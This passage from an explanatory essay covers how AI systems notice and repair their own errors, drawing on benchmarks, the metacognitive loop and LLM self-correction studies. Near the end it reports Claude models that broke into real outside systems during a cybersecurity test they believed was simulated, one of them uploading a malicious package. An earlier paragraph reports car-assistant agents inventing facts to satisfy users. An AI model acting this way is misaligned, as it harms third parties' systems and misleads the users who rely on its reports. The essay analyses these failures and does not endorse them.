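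The order of answering is another likely cause. CORE-100 requires the chosen option on the first line of each reply, so a model that reasons in its visible reply must commit to an answer before it lists any conditions. Jo blames this order for the failures in the long prompt. Models that reason privately before replying should be less affected, and the only reliable gain from breaking down the goal did come from such a model, DeepSeek R1. However, GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and breaking down the goal made it slightly worse, so order is probably only part of the explanation. Running CORE-100 again with the answer on the last line would be an easy way to test this.

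Grading can also distort these comparisons. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions described the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the constraint had been removed. With neutral instructions, it made no mistakes in 480 answers. Such grading errors may explain why Li, Krishnan and Padman found much greater harm from similar prompts, which in their experiment widened the gap between accuracy with and without the constraint by about 45 points on average.

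A prompt can raise a model's total score and still worsen the problem it was meant to fix. On HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51% to 58%. The whole gain came from questions with no constraint, while the share on questions with a constraint fell from 67% to 57%.

A developer who wants a kitchen assistant to notice spoiled milk should therefore test any new instruction on pairs of cases, such as a fresh carton and an unopened long-life carton, both left out all weekend. The test should use the complete system prompt that the assistant will run with for customers, and the model should reason before giving advice.

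### Which models the results cover

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models in SaliTrap are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. CORE-100 covers ten models as they were in July 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Jo's experiments cover only two versions of Claude Sonnet, and the experiments on activations cover only two small models with public weights.

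SimpleBench scores have risen fast, so newer models probably miss fewer constraints. But SimpleBench and BrainBench don't pair their questions, so they can't show whether a model also applies constraints that aren't there. On CORE-100, later models weren't always more selective. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, scored 0.84, ahead of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

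## Using common sense to notice and repair a system's own errors

Even with a good prompt, some errors get through, so a system also needs to find them afterwards, in an answer it has already given or an action it has already taken. Suppose a user asks an assistant how much milk to buy for a party of 20 guests, each of whom will drink one cup of coffee. The assistant allows 30 millilitres per cup and answers "60 litres". Its working is:

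```
20 guests × 30 ml = 600 ml
600 ml ÷ 10       = 60 litres
```

A result of 60 litres of milk for 20 guests conflicts with common sense, because it allows three litres per guest and a coffee cup holds about a quarter of a litre. Common sense also helps locate the error. Twenty guests and 30 millilitres each are ordinary amounts, and the multiplication is right, but 600 millilitres is less than three cupfuls and can't fill 60 one-litre cartons, so the error must be in the conversion to litres. Dividing by 1,000 corrects the result to 0.6 litres, and since shops sell milk in whole cartons, the user should buy one litre.

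This kind of check catches only large errors. If the assistant had allowed 45 millilitres per cup, it would have answered 0.9 litres, which is 50% more than the guests needed but would not have conflicted with any everyday expectation. The expectation is also only a default, since a café owner who serves 20 cups a day and is buying for 100 days does need 60 litres.

### The case for broad knowledge

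Researchers have long disagreed about how much a system must know to correct itself. Lenat and two colleagues argued in 1985 that when specialist knowledge runs out, people handle the unexpected by using increasingly general knowledge and by borrowing from unrelated subjects. A doctor who has run out of ideas might think of a disease as an invading army and try to contain it. Only a program that knows about many subjects can do this, which was one reason for building Cyc.

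Lenat and Marcus later put more weight on a system's knowledge of itself. In their view, a trustworthy AI should know what it does and doesn't know and how good it is at various tasks. It should be able to pause while solving a problem, judge whether its current method is working and switch to another. If new information overturns an earlier answer, the system may also have to tell the people who relied on that answer.

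Lenhart Schubert, who led the work on the extraction program KNEXT, connects the two kinds of knowledge. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, argues that a system with a poor understanding of the world will have an equally poor model of itself. One of his examples is a household robot that somebody asks whether anyone phoned while they were out. The robot remembers no call, but it may have been too far from the phone to hear one. It therefore needs further premises:

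```
The robot hears any phone that rings nearby while it is running.
It remembers such events for at least several days.
Its records show that it was running and near the phone all day.
It remembers no call.
So nobody phoned.
```

The first premise combines common sense about phones with knowledge of the robot's hearing, and the next two concern only the robot. If a neighbour later says that she did phone, the robot can check the premises for the false one, perhaps its record of where it had been. A robot that treated "no memory of a call" as "no call" would have no premises to check.

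Push Singh, who helped to start Open Mind Common Sense, wanted to build common-sense knowledge into many small programs called critics, each of which detects one kind of problem and suggests a response. In *Computing commonsense*, Singh, Minsky and Eslick (2004) describe a critic that suggests trying a variant of an action that worked but had bad side effects. Another suggests reversing the order of two goals when reaching one made the other harder. Other critics monitor the system's reasoning. If the system repeats the same attempt several times, one of these critics treats the process that chooses the attempts as faulty.

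They illustrate this with two simulated robots. Blue has built a tower two blocks high and wants a third block. It reaches for one but can't get to it, and a critic detects that the method has failed. Blue finds no other way to get the block by itself, so it considers asking for help. Pink is close enough to reach the block, but may want it for itself. Since Pink has noticed the tower and could help with very little effort, Blue says that it can't reach the block and points to it. The researchers break this short exchange into 31 steps, which draw on knowledge of space, bodies, ownership and other people's goals, and they call even this list greatly simplified.

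Singh's doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (2005), describes a working version in which the critics draw on a library of stories about everyday interactions. Two simulated robots build a table together. When Pink wrongly infers that Green wants to take the table apart, Green notices the misunderstanding and explains what it wants. The program shows that the design can work, but one detailed scenario in a small simulated world can't show how many critics or stories a real household would need.

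Cycorp's experience supports the emphasis on self-knowledge. According to Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, early versions of KRAKEN, a program that added knowledge to Cyc by questioning users, did not represent why they were asking a question. They couldn't choose the most useful question or recognise that their questions might annoy the user, even though they could draw on Cyc, one of the largest collections of common sense ever built. Cycorp responded by recording each conversation in a form that the program could reason about.

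### The metacognitive loop

Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and their colleagues argue that however much a system knows, the world will produce situations that its knowledge doesn't cover. They think people get through these situations with a few general strategies that machines could also use. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, lists nine: give up, ask for help, try again, ignore the problem, make small random changes, confirm the data, check the equipment, shut down, and start training.

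The metacognitive loop, in which a system monitors its own thinking, has three stages. In the *note* stage, the system compares what it expected with what it observes and registers any anomaly. In the *assess* stage, it estimates how serious the anomaly is and what caused it. In the *guide* stage, it carries out a response and watches the result. If the response fails, the system treats the failure as a new anomaly and starts the loop again, usually with a different response.

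Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, describe a version in which an expectation becomes a belief when its time comes, so that a disappointment shows up as a contradiction. Their example is someone waiting in a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon:

```
12:00   Observed: friend not here.   Expected at 12:00: friend here.
12:02   Beliefs now include both "friend here" and "friend not here".
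12:03   Contradiction noted. Type: missed appointment. Response: phone the friend.
```

The program looks up the type of anomaly in a list that it can extend as it learns, and each type has its own list of responses. If no type matches, the program uses a general strategy, such as asking for help. The reasoning is deliberately shallow, because too long a check would itself stop the system from working. If the loop makes no progress for long enough, the program treats that as an anomaly too.

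Their favourite example is a robot vehicle in the Grand Challenge, DARPA's race for driverless vehicles, that ran into a chain-link fence it couldn't see and stayed there, spinning its wheels. With the loop, the vehicle would have expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving, without needing to know what a fence was. Small random movements might have freed it, and if not, it could at least have stopped wasting effort. This argument is hypothetical, since nobody tested the loop on that vehicle.

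### The grid world and the tank game

The researchers tested the loop on reinforcement learners, programs that find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Each learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, which was enough to learn a good route, the researchers abruptly changed the values of the rewards. The larger the change, the worse ordinary learners did, because they kept acting on habits that no longer worked.

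A simple version of the loop tracked the average reward per turn, the average time between rewards and the reward expected in each square. After every third violation of its expectations, it made the learner start again from scratch. This rule beat ordinary learning when the change was large. A more refined version chose between doing nothing, exploring more for a while and relearning everything. For example, if the only change was that rewards took longer to arrive, it made the learner explore, on the assumption that the learner was going round in circles. If the values of the rewards had also changed considerably, it made the learner relearn everything.

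The refined version did best overall. Anderson and Perlis write that such a learner always performs at least as well as a standard one, but they also report that theirs did somewhat worse after medium-sized changes. The second statement is more plausible, because much of what the learner knows may still be useful after a medium-sized change, which makes it harder to tell whether relearning is worthwhile.

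Another test used Bolo, a computer game in which players drive tanks and capture gun posts called pillboxes. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues gave their player a simple plan to find a pillbox and drive over it. This worked on undefended pillboxes, but when the researchers added armoured ones that fired back, the first of these destroyed the tank.

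The loop had predicted that the tank would survive, so it flagged the tank's destruction as an anomaly. It compared the pillbox that had destroyed the tank with those the player had captured and found that only the first had intact armour. None of the player's actions was known to reduce armour, so the loop ranked them by how likely they were to do so and tried them in that order. Firing at the pillbox reduced its armour, so the loop added this step to the plan.

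### What the expectations presuppose

These results support the claim that a short list of strategies can handle many errors. They are weaker evidence that a system can do without world knowledge, because the designers had already built a lot of it into the expectations. The table compares the cases with the example of the milk for the party.

| Case | What the system expects | What it needs in order to expect this |
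|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at the fence | Driving forward changes its position | A measure of position, and the goal of moving forward |
| Grid-world learner | Rewards come as often as before | A record of its own past rewards |
| Tank player | The tank survives | A sensor for the tank's destruction, and a designer who chose to watch it |
| Milk for the party | Nobody takes three litres of milk in a coffee | The size of a cup, the size of a litre and how people drink coffee |

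The grid-world learner needs the least built-in knowledge, because it can derive its expectations from its own experience. The tank player needs more than it seems to. Its designers wrote the original plans by hand, gave it sensors that distinguish armoured pillboxes from others, and supplied a procedure for adding steps to a plan. Its search for a solution was short because they had already divided the world into pillboxes, armour and a few possible actions.

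Trial and error also did little harm in Bolo, since the game gives a player a new tank whenever it loses one. A household robot that tested its actions on a full glass of milk, or on a person, would do damage before it found one that worked. Even the vehicle at the fence needs some knowledge to choose its response safely, because small random movements that make sense beside a fence would be dangerous beside a cliff.

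The loop's dialogue system used social knowledge to repair an error. A user told a program that controls simulated trains to send the Boston train to New York. The program picked a train and moved it, and the user said, "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program sent the same train again. With the loop, the program treated the repeated order as a contradiction, inferred that it had picked the wrong train, and sent a different one. If there was no other train in Boston, it asked for the train's name. This seemingly general strategy relies on the everyday fact that people who say "no" and repeat an order are unhappy with how it was carried out.

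Schmill and colleagues acknowledge that early versions of the loop contained detailed knowledge of the particular system they monitored. Their later design separates the general part into three linked networks of concepts covering signs of trouble, kinds of failure and responses. Suppose the grid-world learner moves into a reward square and gets nothing, although its position changed as expected. This activates the sign "reward not received", which is linked to several possible failures, including a broken sensor and an outdated model of the world. The program tries the response that looks best for the effort it takes. If the trouble continues, it lowers the probability that this response works and tries another.

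The failures need their own network because one sign can have several causes. Haidarian and colleagues say that a designer can attach this module to almost any system by listing what the system expects and which corrections it can make. However, the designer supplies knowledge of the world through that list, including the initial expectations, which the system can adjust later.

Each side is therefore right about a different kind of error. A stuck vehicle, a missing reward and a destroyed tank are easy to detect because events stop matching what the system expects. A system needs little common sense to notice these errors and only a few strategies to respond. An answer of 60 litres produces no such signal until the user is in the shop. To notice it earlier, the system must already know enough about coffee and cups to recognize that the answer is odd. Anderson and Perlis themselves list how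 much self-knowledge a system needs, and of what kind, as an open question.

### Language models reviewing their own answers

Language models have much of the broad knowledge that Lenat wanted, but in 2023 they mostly didn't catch their own errors when asked to look again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer and then improve it, with no outside information. The tests used grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and questions from CommonsenseQA.

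| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 answered half as many CommonsenseQA questions correctly after it was asked to find problems in its answers. The request implied that there were problems, and the wrong options are usually somewhat plausible, so the model switched to another option.

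Earlier studies had reported large improvements from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. That removes the hardest part of the task, noticing the error. With such help, even a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the other four options would improve from 75.8% to about 82%.

The value of a review depends on how many errors it finds and how many right answers it spoils. In a hypothetical example, a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. A check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The system then tries to repair every flagged answer, fixing 70% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiling 20% of the flagged right ones.

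```
Wrong answers flagged    200 × 0.60 = 120     fixed     120 × 0.70 = 84
Right answers flagged    800 × 0.10 =  80     spoiled    80 × 0.20 = 16
Errors afterwards        200 − 84 + 16 = 132
```

The check removes about a third of the errors. Now suppose that it shares the system's blind spot. If the system never considered where the car was when it recommended walking to the car wash, a review by the same system may not consider it either. Say the check now flags only 15% of the wrong answers:

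```
Wrong answers flagged    200 × 0.15 =  30     fixed      30 × 0.70 = 21
Right answers flagged    800 × 0.10 =  80     spoiled    80 × 0.20 = 16
Errors afterwards        200 − 21 + 16 = 195
```

Nearly all the benefit disappears, although the repairs are as good as before. If the check flagged fewer than about 11% of the wrong answers, it would do more harm than good.

A more accurate system also gains less from the same check, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. If 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong at the start instead of 200, the better of the two checks would fix 21 and spoil 19, leaving 48 wrong. With fewer than about 45 wrong at the start, it would spoil more answers than it fixed. This may be part of why GPT-4 lost accuracy in arithmetic, where only 45 of every 1,000 answers were wrong before the check.

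Suppose the system instead passes every flagged answer to a person who always knows the right one. With the better check, the person looks at 200 answers, 80 of which were already right, and 80 errors remain. With the blind spot, the person looks at 110 answers and 170 errors remain. Asking for help keeps the system from spoiling right answers, but it doesn't fix errors that the check missed.

### Training models to correct themselves

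Developers can train a model to make better use of a second attempt. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple methods fail because the model learns to give its best answer on the first attempt and then leave it unchanged. They therefore began by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then gave extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

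After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was only slightly better at correcting its wrong answers but much better at leaving right ones alone. Before the training, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the second attempt corrected 4.6% of all answers and made 15.8% wrong. Afterwards, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% between attempts, with 5.8% of answers corrected and 1.4% made wrong.

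The 2025 results are similar. *Double-Checker* (2025) reports that models which reason at length often repeat the same error when they criticise their own work, and that a modest amount of training on good critiques produced large gains on hard mathematics problems. Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the written reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more of their reasoning on their own approach to the problem, while models often checked claims they had already verified.

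Some of the missing information is available inside the model. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of reasoning models and could often predict whether an answer was correct. The classifiers did not transfer well between subjects, so one trained on mathematics might be unreliable on everyday answers.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can mark millions of practice answers. Everyday questions are harder to mark because the right answer depends on unstated circumstances and sometimes on who is asked. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that the same training would teach a model to flag an implausible quantity, such as 60 litres of milk.

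*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested models as agents, acting as a car's voice assistant with a simulated user and 58 tools for navigation, charging and controlling the vehicle. Some requests were ambiguous, and the assistant had to ask the user or look up the missing information. Even the leading reasoning models handled fewer than half of these tasks consistently, because they acted too early. When a necessary tool or fact was missing, the models frequently invented information to satisfy the user. "Ask for help" is on the Maryland group's list, and these models can ask questions, but they have trouble noticing when they need to.

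Users can also notice a system's errors. SAMI, a social agent for students on Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science, has served more than 11,000 people over ten semesters. Users often asked it to correct what it had recorded about them, partly because its language model had made mistakes. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* describes an added layer that holds a model of SAMI's tasks, methods and knowledge. When a user complains, this layer finds the task that went wrong, updates the stored knowledge and tells the user what it changed. The design combines the self-model that Schubert asked for with something like the loop's three stages. However, it covers only one agent with a fixed set of tasks, and it relies on users' expectations to detect errors.

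### Admitting ignorance

Sometimes a system should repair an error by withdrawing its answer and saying that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. Models trained to reason often did worse than ordinary ones. In some cases their reasoning expressed doubt, but they still gave a confident answer. SaliTrap similarly showed that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it.

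The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the same habit for factual questions. Its AA-Omniscience test looks at the questions a model can't answer correctly and reports how often the model guesses instead of declining, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high effort setting and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

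Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the rest incorrectly and declines the others, it gives 236 wrong answers. At a rate of 4%, the second gives 16, which makes it much easier to rely on. The real models differ in accuracy, however, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, so a buyer has to consider this rate together with accuracy.

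A low guessing rate on the test's factual questions also doesn't show that a model will notice when its answer to an everyday question makes no sense. A model that doesn't know the date of an obscure treaty could detect that gap, since no date comes out as clearly more probable than the others. But the model that answered "60 litres" knew about cups and litres, and it needed to doubt the result of an ordinary calculation.

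### When the expectation itself is wrong

Every check described so far compares a result with an expectation and relies on that expectation being sound. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which the expectation was unsound. Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

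Anthropic, reporting on its own models, concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the models' developers intend, and found no attempt to conceal it in the four cases.

In terms of the metacognitive loop, the models expected that nothing in the test was real, and their observations conflicted with that expectation. The loop's designers do not assume that new information is always more reliable than old beliefs, so they treat a contradiction as a reason to find out which is wrong. The models kept the belief and discounted the observations. The belief also seemed more trustworthy than it was because it came from the people who set up the test, just as the loop's first expectations come from a designer.

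A hypothetical example shows how a false belief of this kind can survive. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, then observes something 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. Later it makes a second, independent observation that favors the real world equally strongly.

```
                            simulation : real     chance of simulation
At the start                    99 : 1                   99%
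After one observation           99 : 20                  83%
After two observations          99 : 400                 20%
```

A model that adds up the evidence should conclude after two observations that its surroundings are probably real. If it instead dismisses each observation separately because a simulation is still the likelier explanation, its confidence that it is in a simulation returns to 99% each time and never falls below 83%. Real cases are less clear, because many observations would be about equally likely in the real world and in a good simulation of it.

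But the model can act sensibly without settling whether it is in a test. If it is 83% confident that it is, there is still about one chance in six that its next step will harm real people. It is common sense not to break into a building just because it is probably a film set. Stopping to ask would have delayed a test by a few minutes, and it would have kept the model out of somebody else's systems if they were real.
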